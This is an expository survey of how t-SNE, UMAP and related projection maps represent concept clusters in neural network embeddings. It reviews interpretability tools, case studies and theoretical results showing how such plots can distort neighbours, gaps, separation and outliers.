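The main thing to look for on these maps is which points are close neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested whether nearby points on a map of handwritten digits belonged to the same class, using a variant of t-SNE that plots a subset of the data but computes similarities from all of it. Classifying each digit by its nearest neighbour on the map gave an error of 5.13%, slightly better than the 5.75% from using its nearest neighbour in the original 784 dimensions. This is good evidence that neighbours on the map tend to share a class, but it doesn't prove that they are the same neighbours as in the original space. Ten well-separated digits are also an easy case.

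The axes have no meaning. The mismatch depends only on distances between positions, so rotating or mirroring a map doesn't change the mismatch. Moving from left to right doesn't correspond to any particular change in the samples, unlike moving along a principal component.

The sizes of groups are no more informative. Wattenberg and colleagues generated two groups, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them at about the same size because it adapts each sample's σᵢ to the local density. A tight concept cluster and a loose one can therefore appear about the same size.

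Distances between groups are more disputed. McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP captures more of the overall arrangement than t-SNE, but they advise against UMAP when the overall arrangement matters most. Some of its advantage may come from its starting positions, which are computed from the graph, whereas the original t-SNE starts at random. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the starting positions strongly affect how faithful either map is.

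Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and sorted the papers' uses of such maps into seven tasks. Drawing on earlier experiments and user studies, they judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for three tasks: finding neighbours, outliers and clusters. They considered the two methods unsuitable for the other four, which were judging distances between samples, distances between clusters, the density of clusters, and how well labelled classes are separated. In 44% of the papers, they found no stated reason for the choice of method.

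### One point for a sample, or one for a whole group

The usual map has one point per sample. In *Concept splatters*, Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner (2022) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. Their map of its embeddings showed four groups instead of ten. A few bags and trousers were near the dresses, apparently because they were long and narrow too. Someone has to open individual pictures to discover this. Colouring the points by class is of limited help, because people struggle to tell more than about twelve colours apart, so it wouldn't work for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

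A simpler map has one point for each class or cluster, placed at the average of its members. It stays readable with thousands of groups and shows which ones resemble each other on average, but it can't show variation within a group. For example, a single point for "shirt" would hide the fact that this class occupied two dense regions in the Fashion-MNIST map. Grossmann and colleagues looked at 25 random pictures from each region and found long sleeves in one and short or no sleeves in the other.

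A point can also represent a direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The map then shows which directions have similar vectors, or similar descriptions if the analyst uses those instead. It doesn't show how much the inputs that activate each direction vary, so the analyst needs a separate map of those inputs to see whether a direction for "dog" responds to several kinds of dog.

### A new map for one cluster

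An analyst interested in one cluster can zoom in on it or compute a new map from its members alone. Zooming enlarges the existing layout, including any errors in it. Grossmann and colleagues note that a flat map loses many of the neighbour relations in the embedding, so categories may overlap on the full map without overlapping in the embedding. Their tool therefore lets users recompute the map after selecting a category.

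The appendix to *Concept Splatters* does this for shirts, T-shirts and pullovers. The division between short and long sleeves remains, but finer variation also becomes visible, including several long-sleeved T-shirts, which one would not expect from the label "T-shirt".

The way UMAP applies repulsion probably explains part of the improvement. The three classes make up 30% of the collection, so on the full map about 70% of the random samples that push a shirt away are shoes, bags, trousers and other items. That repulsion does little to spread the tops apart from one another. On the new map, all the repulsion is between tops. The improvement is judged by eye, though, and the appendix doesn't measure whether the new map preserves more neighbours.

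Recomputing can also disorient users. One of the four people who tried the tool, a science communicator, had some trouble following the map when distances changed. On a map of ImageNet photographs, fish held by people were far from other fish before recomputation and much closer afterwards. The change is understandably confusing, but it is also a useful warning against relying on the original distance.

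McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP's approximations can produce poor maps for fewer than 500 samples. The imagined cluster of 200 photographs of dogs in snow is below that limit, and six dogs are far too few for either UMAP or t-SNE. For t-SNE, the perplexity should be smaller than the number of samples, or the program may behave unpredictably.

### Neighbour lists, thumbnails and titles

A map of unlabelled dots shows that groups exist without showing what is in them. The tool described in *Embedding Projector* set the pattern for adding this information in 2016. Its designers' interviews with colleagues at Google produced a list of three tasks:

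- inspecting the neighbours of a single point
- viewing the overall geometry and finding clusters
- finding directions with a meaning, such as one from "man" to "woman"

The tool uses PCA to show the overall geometry and t-SNE to show neighbours and clusters. In the PCA view, users can plot any two or three of the first ten components. To see a direction, the user enters two text searches, and the tool draws an axis between the averages of the two sets of results. In a collection of common email phrases, one such axis showed a surprisingly regular relationship between phrases ending in full stops and those ending in exclamation marks.

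The most useful feature for checking a map is the neighbour list. Clicking on a point lists its nearest neighbours in the original space, with their distances, and highlights them on the map. If some of the highlighted points are far from the clicked point, the map has separated real neighbours. Users can also replace the dots with images, or isolate a group and run PCA or t-SNE on it alone.

The paper recommends t-SNE for both tasks. By Jeon and colleagues' standards, this is partly right, because t-SNE can help find clusters but does not reliably show the geometry between them.

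Showing every image works for a few hundred points, but thousands of thumbnails cover one another. One solution is to lay a grid over the map and show only the image nearest the centre of each cell. Grossmann and colleagues object that this can miss rare categories and small variations.

Their alternative, the concept splatter, combines the map with a hierarchy of categories, such as "trousers" under "clothing". For each category, the tool estimates how densely that category's samples cover the map and outlines the dense regions. Less smoothing breaks large regions into smaller ones, which show more of the variation within a category.

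The tool shows panels of thumbnails for up to six regions at a time. Each panel has one example for each of the region's most common labels, up to nine, with a bar showing the label's share of the region's samples. The region's title is the most specific category that covers at least 95% of its samples, so an accurate title can still omit a subgroup that makes up 4% of the region. For word embeddings, the tool gives priority to common words as examples, which makes panels easier to read but hides unusual members.

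Grossmann and colleagues treat overlapping regions as a sign that a network confuses two categories, which is close to judging class separation, a use Jeon and colleagues advise against. The results give some support to this reading. Most of the misclassified tops were where the regions for shirts, T-shirts and pullovers overlapped. Grossmann and colleagues also computed, for each of the ten classes, the share of images closer to their own class's centroid than to any other. The correlation between this share and the network's accuracy was 0.85 on the map and 0.91 in the original embedding. The map preserved most of this relationship, but the test covered only one small network with ten classes.

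### Maps at several levels of detail

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is harder to map because it can have hundreds of thousands of directions. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, which arranges these directions, or features, on a hierarchy of maps. The top map shows a small number of representative features, called landmarks. Selecting some of them opens a more detailed map of the features they represent.

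The method behind it, HUMAP, starts with UMAP's weighted neighbour graph. It then simulates random walks in which the probability of stepping from i to j is

Tᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ / Σ pᵢₘ, summed over the neighbours m of i,

where pᵢⱼ is the weight of the link. The most frequently visited points become the landmarks for the next level up. HUMAP treats two landmarks as similar if the neighbourhoods they represent overlap, and applies UMAP to these similarities to draw the upper map. Repeating the procedure adds further levels. Random walks also determine which lower-level points belong to each landmark.

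Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried the tool on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small language model. For each feature, they collected the 16 pieces of text that activated it most and asked GPT-5 mini for a short explanation. They then converted the explanations to vectors with a separate text-embedding model and mapped them. One landmark represented 20 features about markers and symbols. On the more detailed map, these separated into programming symbols, placeholders and list separators.

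The map therefore places features by how similar their descriptions are, not by their directions. Depending on GPT-5 mini's wording, two features with perpendicular directions can be neighbours, and two with nearly identical directions can be far apart. The descriptions are also based only on the strongest activations, so they have the same weaknesses as top-ranked examples.

One feature's explanation mentions file extensions such as "yml", the "M" in "M.V.P.", and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The researchers' category for it is "Programming, glyphs, and emojis", which fits only part of that list. A user can notice the mismatch by clicking on the feature to see its explanation and the texts that activate it, but not from its position on the map.

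The choice of landmarks raises a similar concern, because random walks tend to visit hubs. A vague explanation about "short tokens used as labels" may resemble hundreds of others and so become a landmark, while a precise one stays on the lower levels.

Concept Explorer draws a larger circle for a landmark that represents more features, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler suggest looking for rare concepts among the small circles. A small circle means that few other features have similar explanations, but the feature itself may still be active in many sentences.

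## What these displays have revealed about cluster contents

Most findings about what concept clusters contain begin with someone looking at a map or a page of example images. Some studies stop there, while others check that impression against labels, count how often a pattern occurs, or alter the input to see whether the model's output changes.

### From colours to kinds of object

Vielhaben and colleagues followed clusters from layer to layer in four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. One model learned to predict ImageNet labels. CLIP learned to match web images with text, DINO to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image, and MAE to fill in missing pixels.

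They took one vector from each of 315,770 ImageNet photographs by averaging over a block of 16 patches, usually near the centre. At each layer, UMAP compressed the vectors to 50 dimensions and HDBSCAN grouped them into clusters of at least 50.

The resulting display, a "concept atlas", is a UMAP map with one point per cluster. Next to each point are four photographs from the cluster, with the relevant patch outlined. The four are chosen at random, which gives a fairer impression of the cluster than the top of a similarity ranking. But a subgroup that makes up a tenth of a cluster would be missing from about two-thirds of such samples.

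The atlas positions clusters by membership scores, which run from 0 to 1 and which HDBSCAN can compute for every vector and every cluster. If P(i) and Q(i) are the scores of vector i for two clusters, the distance between the clusters is the average over all pairs of vectors i and j of

| |P(i) − P(j)| − |Q(i) − Q(j)| |.

The distance between two clusters is small if they separate the same pairs of vectors. If every vector belonged entirely to one cluster or to none, the distance would depend only on the clusters' sizes, so clusters of equal size would all be equally far apart. Any arrangement by meaning in the atlas therefore comes from vectors that belong partly to several clusters.

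In DINO's first layer, many clusters grouped patches by colour, with shades of blue in one part of the atlas and reds and oranges in another. By layer 6, most clusters showed patterns or textures. By layer 11, they were more abstract, and clusters of necks, shoulders and legs were close together. Vielhaben and colleagues judged this progression by eye. They divided the three atlases into 7, 15 and 30 regions and looked at four random clusters from each.

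The labels support part of this interpretation. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, clusters agreed much more with ImageNet's classes after layer 6, which is also where their agreement with the patch's position in the picture fell most. So later clusters depended more on what a photograph showed and less on where in it the patch came from. The labels can't confirm that the earliest clusters represent colour, but measuring the average colour of the patches in each cluster would test this directly.

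The researchers' warning about colour clusters that look like dog clusters matters most in the early layers. When they paired DINO's early clusters with similar ones in MAE, they found it hard to say what the less similar pairs had in common. Pairs from layer 10, such as owl faces or flames, were easier to interpret.

The layer 11 atlas for the model trained on labels looked less organised by meaning than the other three, in which dogs and their relatives formed a distinct region. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that training on labels pushes similar categories apart so that the model doesn't confuse them, and that this probably makes the model less useful for other tasks.

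This claim calls for caution because some of the disorder may come from UMAP. In that model, the mismatch between distances before and after UMAP's compression rose sharply from layer 8 onwards, and repeated runs agreed less. The researchers say they trust the clustering in those layers less. Supervision may not be the only other cause, since DINO's class tokens at layer 11 also looked less organised than its patches.

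The colours on the atlas are unreliable too. Each cluster takes its colour from the most common category among its photographs, so a patch of grass under a dog counts as "canine". The table of categories also lists the Afghan hound under artifacts, the Old English sheepdog under clothing and the beaver under furniture.

Repeated clustering runs agreed with a score of about 0.84 in the late layers of most models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score is a version of the Rand index adapted for partial membership. The ordinary Rand index is the share of pairs of samples that two clusterings treat alike. Two unrelated divisions into 100 equal clusters would score about 98% on it, because nearly every pair is apart in both. The partial-membership version has a different baseline, so 0.84 is hard to judge without a comparison against shuffled scores. Noise rates fell in later layers, but agreement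 between runs fell too.

A better check uses the order of the layers. A layer usually changes its input only moderately, so its clusters should match those of a neighbouring layer most closely. For class tokens, this held in 75% to 100% of layers, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 91% for k-means clusters. For patches, k-means did equally well in two of the four models. The clusters therefore contain something that persists between layers.

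### Palm trees, watermarks and rulers

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, looked for features that a model should not rely on. Their tool, SemanticLens, maps neurons instead of images. It collects the images that activate a neuron most, crops them to the part that matters, and passes them to a second model F that handles both images and text. The neuron's position is the average

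ϑ = (1/m) Σ F(xᵢ),

where x₁, …, xₘ are the cropped images. An m of 30 was enough for the average to settle in their ImageNet tests. As with Concept Explorer's map of descriptions, a point's position depends on a second model and on the strongest examples only.

In a UMAP map of the penultimate layer of ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, neurons for animals were on the left and neurons for transport were in the centre. More than a hundred neurons matched the word "dog".

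Dreyer and colleagues found the unwanted content by examining neurons that had no label. SemanticLens gives a neuron a label from a prepared list only if the neuron's vector is more similar to that label than to an empty text. Some neurons that contributed to the class "ox" matched nothing on the list. The images associated with these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks.

A possible explanation is that the training photographs included farmers ploughing with oxen, palm trees in the background and watermarks. The same neurons also mattered for other classes. The palm tree neuron contributed to "thatch" and "swimming trunks", and the watermark neuron to "safe" and "bulletproof vest".

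The paper gives the number 179 to two neurons in the same layer, the neuron for Indian people and one for long-furred animals on grass. This may be a misprint, or a single neuron may respond to both, in which case a single averaged position would hide one of its two themes.

To test whether these associations affect the classifier, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of people, palm trees and carts without any oxen, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. The AUC, which is the probability that a random ox photograph outscores a random generated picture, was above 0.98 when the pictures contained only one of the three features. It fell to 0.91 for pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of these.

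This is much stronger evidence than the map because it shows the output changing, but it doesn't cover watermarks. Dreyer and colleagues also report unwanted or background features in all 26 other classes they examined, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". Those results draw on both similarity to text labels and relevance scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to a prediction.

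They then examined a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or "other", using a version of CLIP trained on skin images as the second model. The map contained neurons for medically useful signs, such as a blue-white veil, but also for red skin, blue plasters and the scale bars of rulers. According to the relevance scores, red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", and rulers slightly towards melanoma.

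Switching off 40 of the layer's 512 neurons barely reduced the network's sensitivity to these features. When the researchers tinted the images red, accuracy on the "other" class still dropped by more than 20%. Retraining was far more effective. To retrain the network, they removed the affected photographs and pasted rulers, plasters and similar features onto random images, so that the features no longer predicted the diagnosis.

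The first remedy failed, which suggests that the network also detects the unwanted features through neurons that the labelling missed. The red tint made "other" images harder to classify, which is puzzling, because if red skin counts towards "other", the tint should have made them easier to classify. Perhaps the network responds differently to an artificial tint than to naturally red skin. Either way, the relevance scores did not predict the tint's effect.

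### A numerical check for subgroups

Dreyer and colleagues also score how likely a neuron's images are to contain more than one theme. They split the images into two clusters, add up the vectors in each, and compute

1 − cos(s₁, s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two sums. A score near 0 means that the two halves point the same way, and the maximum is 2. In user studies with more than 218 participants, this score and two related ones, for how clear a neuron's theme is and how similar two neurons are, had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements.

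For the six dog photographs, the snow images add up to (−10, 1, 1) and the grass images to (10, −1, −1). These sums point in opposite directions, so the score is 2. This doesn't confirm the two groups, because the six vectors add up to zero and any other split would also give opposite sums and a score of 2, unless both sums were zero. The check is useless for any cluster that has been centred on its own average, which PCA requires.

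### Near cars and distant cars

A concept such as "car" can itself contain several clusters. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, looked for them by computing a separate vector for each concept in each image. They used photographs from COCO in which annotators had outlined the objects. A network layer produces a stack of coarse maps f₁(x), …, f_C(x) of an image x, one for each channel. The method looks for weights v₁, …, v_C such that the sum

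Σ vₖ fₖ(x)

is high inside the outline and low outside it. The list of weights is the image's vector for that concept.

Earlier methods fit one set of weights to all images at once, which averages over the variants of a concept. Fitting each image separately preserves the variants, but the weights then also depend on the background, because they describe what distinguishes a particular car from the street in that image.

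Mikriukov and colleagues did this for 3,212 outlined examples of 19 concepts in six networks. For each network, they grouped the car vectors with Ward's method and inspected the resulting tree. Both object detectors, YOLOv5 and DETR, had separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four image classifiers had groups only for near and middle-distance cars. The researchers point out that the classifiers learned from ImageNet, where the object usually fills the picture, and that their deeper layers have low resolution.

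The researchers chose by hand where to cut each tree and named the groups by eye. A lower cut might have produced a third group in a classifier too, so the contrast between detectors and classifiers is weaker than it sounds. The outlines record how much of the picture each car fills, which makes a simple test possible.

Some numerical evidence supports the subgroups in general. Mikriukov and colleagues used the average vector of each subgroup to outline concepts in images. These averages did about as well as a single vector trained on all the images, or slightly better, while one average over the whole concept did worse. However, the comparison used the best-matching subgroup for each image, which gives the subgroups an advantage.

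Images of people formed smaller groups by activity, including tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. The researchers again identified these groups by eye, and backgrounds such as courts, snow and water may account for much of the grouping. But a search for images similar to one of baseball players also returned skiers, in quite different settings, so the background can't be the whole explanation.

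### Mixed categories and outliers

Mikriukov and colleagues also clustered all the concepts together and used COCO's labels to measure the clusters' purity, which is the share of vectors whose label is the most common one in their cluster. Even at each network's best layer, average purity was only 0.30 to 0.61, with 17 to 21 clusters on average.

Cars, trucks and buses were among the categories most often mixed together in clusters, partly because annotators had sometimes labelled the same vehicle as both a car and a truck, and partly because "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, some of which resemble cars or buses. The purity scores show that categories overlap, but these two explanations come from looking at images in the mixed clusters. The networks placed capybaras, which none of them had seen in training, among other animals and sometimes among brown bears.

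To find outliers, the researchers summed each vector's distances to all others of the same concept and looked at the images with the largest totals. Some had faulty outlines, such as a capybara with only its contour marked. Others were blurred, had an unusual background, or showed only part of the subject, such as a person's hand.

This ranking is the reverse of the one that selects a medoid, and subgroups can distort it in the same way. Among the six dogs, F has the largest total distance (36.6) and C the second largest (32.1). F is at the far end of the grass group and C at the far end of the snow group. Their totals are high mainly because each is far from the other group, so neither photograph is necessarily unusual.

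A vector can also be an outlier because the fitting failed. In a test on 950 images, the method produced no overlap with the outline for 10.2% of images in the last layer of one vision transformer, though the share was far lower in most other deep layers. A broken outline is easy to recognise and correct, so the ranking is useful for finding labelling errors. It's less clear whether the network makes mistakes on the outlier images, a question Mikriukov and colleagues leave for future work.

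### Several ways to draw a pizza

*Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) looks for subgroups on a much larger scale. The drawings come from QuickDraw, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to sketch something while a neural network tries to guess what it is. Pera, Martino and colleagues started with 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts and kept about 223 million after limiting how many each country could contribute per concept.

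DINOv2 turned each sketch into 384 numbers. PCA reduced these to 40, and UMAP reduced those 40 to two. The researchers then clustered each concept's two-dimensional map with DBSCAN, a simpler relative of HDBSCAN that uses a single distance threshold. Where this left too many drawings as noise, they laid a grid over the map and joined neighbouring cells that contained many drawings.

The median concept had two clusters. Doughnuts formed one cluster, watermelons nine and crows 21. Pizzas split into slices and whole pizzas, and phones into landlines and several kinds of smartphone. Fish split into left-facing and right-facing fish, so clear subgroups need not differ in meaning.

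Clustering on the flat map is risky because UMAP can split a continuous group. For a different purpose, Pera and colleagues computed each cluster's centroid from the image embeddings and found the most similar other centroid. The closest cluster belonged to the same concept in only 6.3% of cases, whereas if UMAP had simply split groups in two, the halves would often be each other's closest match. The best match for pizza slices was a cluster of triangles, and whole pizzas ranked 284th out of 344 concepts.

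This supports the larger splits, such as the one between slices and whole pizzas, but it can't validate every boundary. A different distance threshold might merge some of the 21 crow clusters.

To test the clusters against players' locations, the researchers calculated which clusters of each concept were more common in each country, and used this to measure how similar countries were. The resulting network resembled one based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, 32% more closely than a network based on word embeddings did. The clustering did not use players' locations, so the clusters must contain some real cultural information. But the word-based network was a weak baseline because it treats all countries with the same main language as identical.

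The true variety is probably greater than the maps show. The data include only sketches that the game's network recognised, so drawings too unusual for it to recognise are missing. A round could also end as soon as the network guessed correctly, before the player added details that might have distinguished one style from another.

### Cats, wolves and bears along an axis

Some differences within a group may be gradual, like the height of the jump in the frisbee photographs. *SEMASIA* (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of embeddings from 1,697 vision models on eight image datasets. To show how concepts are arranged, it plots the embeddings from one of these models, a version of Apple's AIMv2 that represents each image with 2,048 numbers.

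On a t-SNE map of images from seven datasets, coloured by source, each dataset mostly forms its own cluster. The source of an image therefore has a large effect on its position, much as it did for the BERT sentences from different collections. The colours also confirm that some clusters mix sources. Flowers from two datasets share a region, and large mammals and vehicles from several datasets also come together.

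A second display uses UMAP with six dimensions instead of two. Each dimension is a vertical line, and each image is a path that crosses every line at the height of its coordinate. Among the large carnivores, one axis separates cats from the rest and another separates wolves from bears. Among aquatic mammals, one axis separates whales and dolphins from furry animals, and another separates seals from beavers and otters.

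Pandolfo and colleagues interpret the axes of their UMAP plot as meaningful features along which the animals vary. Class labels support the separation, but the researchers interpreted the axes by looking at the plot. UMAP's axes are arbitrary, and rotating the layout would change what each one separates. The weekday circles and the frisbee directions, by contrast, came from PCA, where each axis is a fixed direction in the embedding.

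The evidence for gradual change is also weak. The large carnivores in this dataset, CIFAR-100, belong to only five classes: bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf. An axis that separates cats from wolves may reflect a gradual change in appearance or a gap between two groups. Gradual properties are easier to confirm when they were recorded, as timing and joint positions were in the robot-control study.

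The large collection provides firmer evidence about the overall shape of embeddings. Pandolfo and colleagues compared models that differed in one respect, such as size or training data, using 224 to 7,260 observations per comparison. Larger models spread images over a wider region and used more dimensions, but concentrated more of the variance in a few leading directions. Fine-tuning a model on a smaller dataset shrank the region and reduced the number of dimensions in use. These results come from regressions on measured properties of the vectors, so they don't depend on how anyone reads a plot. However, they don't show what any particular cluster contains.

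## How a projection can misrepresent a cluster

A projection can create false neighbours, which are close on the plane but not in the embedding, and missing neighbours, which are close in the embedding but not on the plane. In the PCA plot of the six dogs, A is closer to D, on grass, than to C, on snow, which reverses their order in the embedding. If we count each image's two nearest as its neighbours, D is a false neighbour of A and C is a missing one.

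### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two standard scores measure how common and how serious these errors are. The analyst chooses a number of neighbours, k. The false neighbours of a sample i are those among its k nearest on the plane but not among its k nearest in the embedding. If r(i, j) is the position of j in the list of i's nearest neighbours in the embedding, the trustworthiness of a plot of n samples is

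T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] · Σ (r(i, j) − k),

summed over every sample i and its false neighbours j. Continuity uses the same formula with missing neighbours and their positions on the plane. As long as k is less than half of n, both scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best.

For the six dogs with k = 2, the factor in front of the sum is 2/60, or 1/30. D is third in A's list in the embedding, so it adds 3 − 2 = 1, and trustworthiness is 1 − 1/30 ≈ 0.967. C is third in A's list on the plane, so continuity is also 0.967. With k = 1 both scores are 1, because every image keeps its nearest neighbour.

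The choice of k can change which display scores better. Suppose we drop the second principal component and place the dogs along the first. With k = 2 both scores rise to 1, because C is again closer to A than D is. With k = 1 they fall to 0.958, because C's nearest neighbour is now B instead of A. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) asks whether k should match the perplexity or number of neighbours used to make the map, a question without an agreed answer.

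### Gaps that neighbour scores overlook

People see groups in a scatterplot because of the empty space between them, but Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, found that trustworthiness hardly responds to false gaps. They scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat square in three-dimensional space. PCA recovered the square exactly, while t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 broke it into clumps. Trustworthiness barely differed between the two plots, because a narrow gap changes few neighbour lists. Stress, a score that compares all pairwise distances, also barely differed.

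Their remedy, the Gap Index, divides the plot into triangles with samples at the corners and none inside. Let a be a triangle's share of the total area on the plot, and â the share that the same three samples take up in the embedding. The deformation of the triangle,

(a − â) / max(a, â),

is positive where the plot stretches the space between samples and negative where it compresses it. A gap that fills 20% of the plot but accounts for 5% in the embedding scores 0.75. The index for the whole plot is

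Σ|a − â| / Σ max(a, â),

which is 0 for a plot without distortion.

Ros and colleagues tested the index on 5,000 random points from a 200-dimensional ball. They started from a layout with no visible groups and moved points relative to 50 randomly chosen anchors until clear gaps opened. The index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, while trustworthiness, continuity and the other scores hardly changed.

Colouring the triangles by their deformation shows where the distortion is. Ros and colleagues did this for a t-SNE map of 10,000 handwritten digits, using embeddings from a small classifier. All ten clusters looked about equally dense, but the colours showed that the 1s were more compact than they appeared and the 5s more spread out. The map had a Gap Index of 0.81, compared with 0.63 for a layout that tries to preserve distances. But it separated the ten digits clearly, and the researchers accept that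 many analysts would still prefer it.

The index cannot detect when an entire plot has been stretched in one direction, because stretching leaves every share of the area unchanged. A more serious problem for concept clusters is that all triangles in high-dimensional data may have similar areas, in which case the index mostly reflects how crowded each part of the plot is.

### One t-SNE plot, many possible datasets

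An analyst who sees two tight, distant groups on a t-SNE map will probably conclude that they are well separated in the embedding. The silhouette score measures how well separated clusters are. For each sample, let a be the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and averaging over all samples gives a value between −1 and 1.

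Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE plot can't show how strongly clusters are separated. For any clustered dataset and any factor ε between 0 and 1, they can construct another with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity but a silhouette score ε times as large.

The construction works because adding a constant to all the squared distances does not affect t-SNE. t-SNE uses the distances to calculate the probability that one sample is another's neighbour. Adding C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator in that formula by exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels. The width σ that produces the chosen perplexity also stays the same.

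Suppose a sample has two neighbours, at distances 1 and 2. With σ = 1, their probabilities are 82% and 18%. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The second neighbour was twice as far away as the first and is now only 1.5% farther, but the probabilities are still 82% and 18%.

Giving each of the six dog photographs an extra coordinate of its own, equal to √50 ≈ 7.07 for that photograph and 0 for the other five, adds 50 + 50 = 100 to every squared distance between them. The silhouette score for snow against grass falls from 0.50 to 0.14, and adding 10,000 instead of 100 would reduce it to 0.002. t-SNE would treat the original and both altered versions identically.

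Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the order of neighbours. In the altered data, A's nearest neighbours are still B, then C, then D. Trustworthiness and continuity depend only on this order, so they can't be used to tell the datasets apart either.

Bergam and colleagues also altered real data in this way, starting with 50 numbers for each of 2,638 blood cells. The altered data points were all nearly the same distance apart, but their plot looked essentially the same as the original. This confirms that the construction works on a real dataset, but doesn't show that the original plot was misleading.

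The same property makes t-SNE unstable. If two datasets of equal size have completely different plots, adding the same enormous constant to the squared distances in both makes all the distances almost equal. The datasets are then nearly indistinguishable, but t-SNE still gives each one its original plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that this works for any two plots that t-SNE can produce. In a demonstration with 200 points, changing squared distances by at most 1% produced strikingly different plots.

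These are deliberately constructed worst cases, but distances in high-dimensional data do tend to become similar on their own. Independent noise in many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE can usefully ignore this shared amount and show groups that are barely visible in the raw distances.

### The effect of one added sample

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed.

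The added point is an extreme hub, like "someday" at the centre of the weekday ring. With so many dimensions, it is the nearest neighbour of most samples. Much of the probability goes to this point, leaving little to hold the two clusters together. The researchers prove that, with a perplexity of 1, a clustered dataset (silhouette 0.42) and one with no clusters can become impossible to tell apart.

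The effect was milder with real text. For embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 points designed to attract neighbours halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map. Because the added points were artificial, it remains unclear how often natural hubs do comparable damage. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

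An analyst making a new t-SNE map of one concept cluster can accidentally cause this problem by adding the centroid as an extra sample to mark the centre. In a high-dimensional cluster, this is almost exactly the attack described above. Marking the medoid is safer because it is already in the data.

### Outliers that t-SNE pulls in

t-SNE also can't show an extreme outlier. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the widest empty band that separates it from all the other samples, divided by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). In the embedding this number has no upper limit. On a t-SNE plot of many samples it can't exceed about 3.3, and in practice it rarely passed 0.2.

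This happens because t-SNE distributes a total probability of 1 among each sample's neighbours, however distant they are. If F, the most isolated dog, moved from (6, 0, 0) to (60, 0, 0), t-SNE would widen F's bell curve until it covered the usual number of neighbours, and would still pull F towards them on the plot.

This failure also occurs in unaltered real data. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 were fraudulent and stood apart from the rest. PCA kept most of them separate, but t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary records. Jeon and colleagues had listed finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP, but the fraud data and the theorem are good reasons to look for outliers in the embedding rather than in a t-SNE plot.

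### Why a plane cannot keep every neighbour

A better algorithm could avoid some of these failures, but not all. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how many dimensions a map needs to preserve a neighbour graph. They require neighbours to be closer than some distance r, and all other pairs to be at least αr apart. With α = 1, linking every pair closer than r recovers the graph from the map. A smaller α allows non-neighbours to be closer than r too.

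Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all graphs the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, even when α is well below 1. Ordinary flat space is far more restrictive. They cite a 1989 result by Reiterman and others, which implies that with α = 1 almost all graphs of 1,000 samples need at least 67 dimensions.

"Almost all graphs" need not include nearest-neighbour graphs. In a typical graph from the set of all possible graphs, each sample has links to about half of the others, far more than a list of nearest neighbours would contain. Snoeck and colleagues have a separate theorem for graphs in which every sample has the same small number of links. For 10,000 samples, 30 links each and α = 1, its formula gives a minimum of about 1.6 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a plane. The theorem shows that any fixed number of dimensions eventually fails as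 datasets grow, but it doesn't show that a particular plot has failed.

Hubs are a more concrete obstacle. On a plane, at most five points can be within a distance r of a hub and still be at least r from one another. If a hub appears in 100 lists of five nearest neighbours, each of those 100 samples has only four other places on its list, so they must include a group of at least 12 in which no sample lists another. No flat map can preserve these neighbour lists exactly. Since real embeddings have strong hubs, many of their maps must show false neighbours or miss true ones around those hubs.

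### The case for t-SNE and UMAP

Bergam and colleagues cite proofs by Arora, Hu and Kothari and by Linderman and Steinerberger that if the data consist of compact, sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE draws them as separate clusters. These proofs don't conflict with the results above, because they don't show that separate clusters in a plot are also separate in the data, which is what an analyst has to infer. Real data may also fail to meet the proofs' conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander found well-clustered datasets that t-SNE did not display properly even after reasonable tuning.

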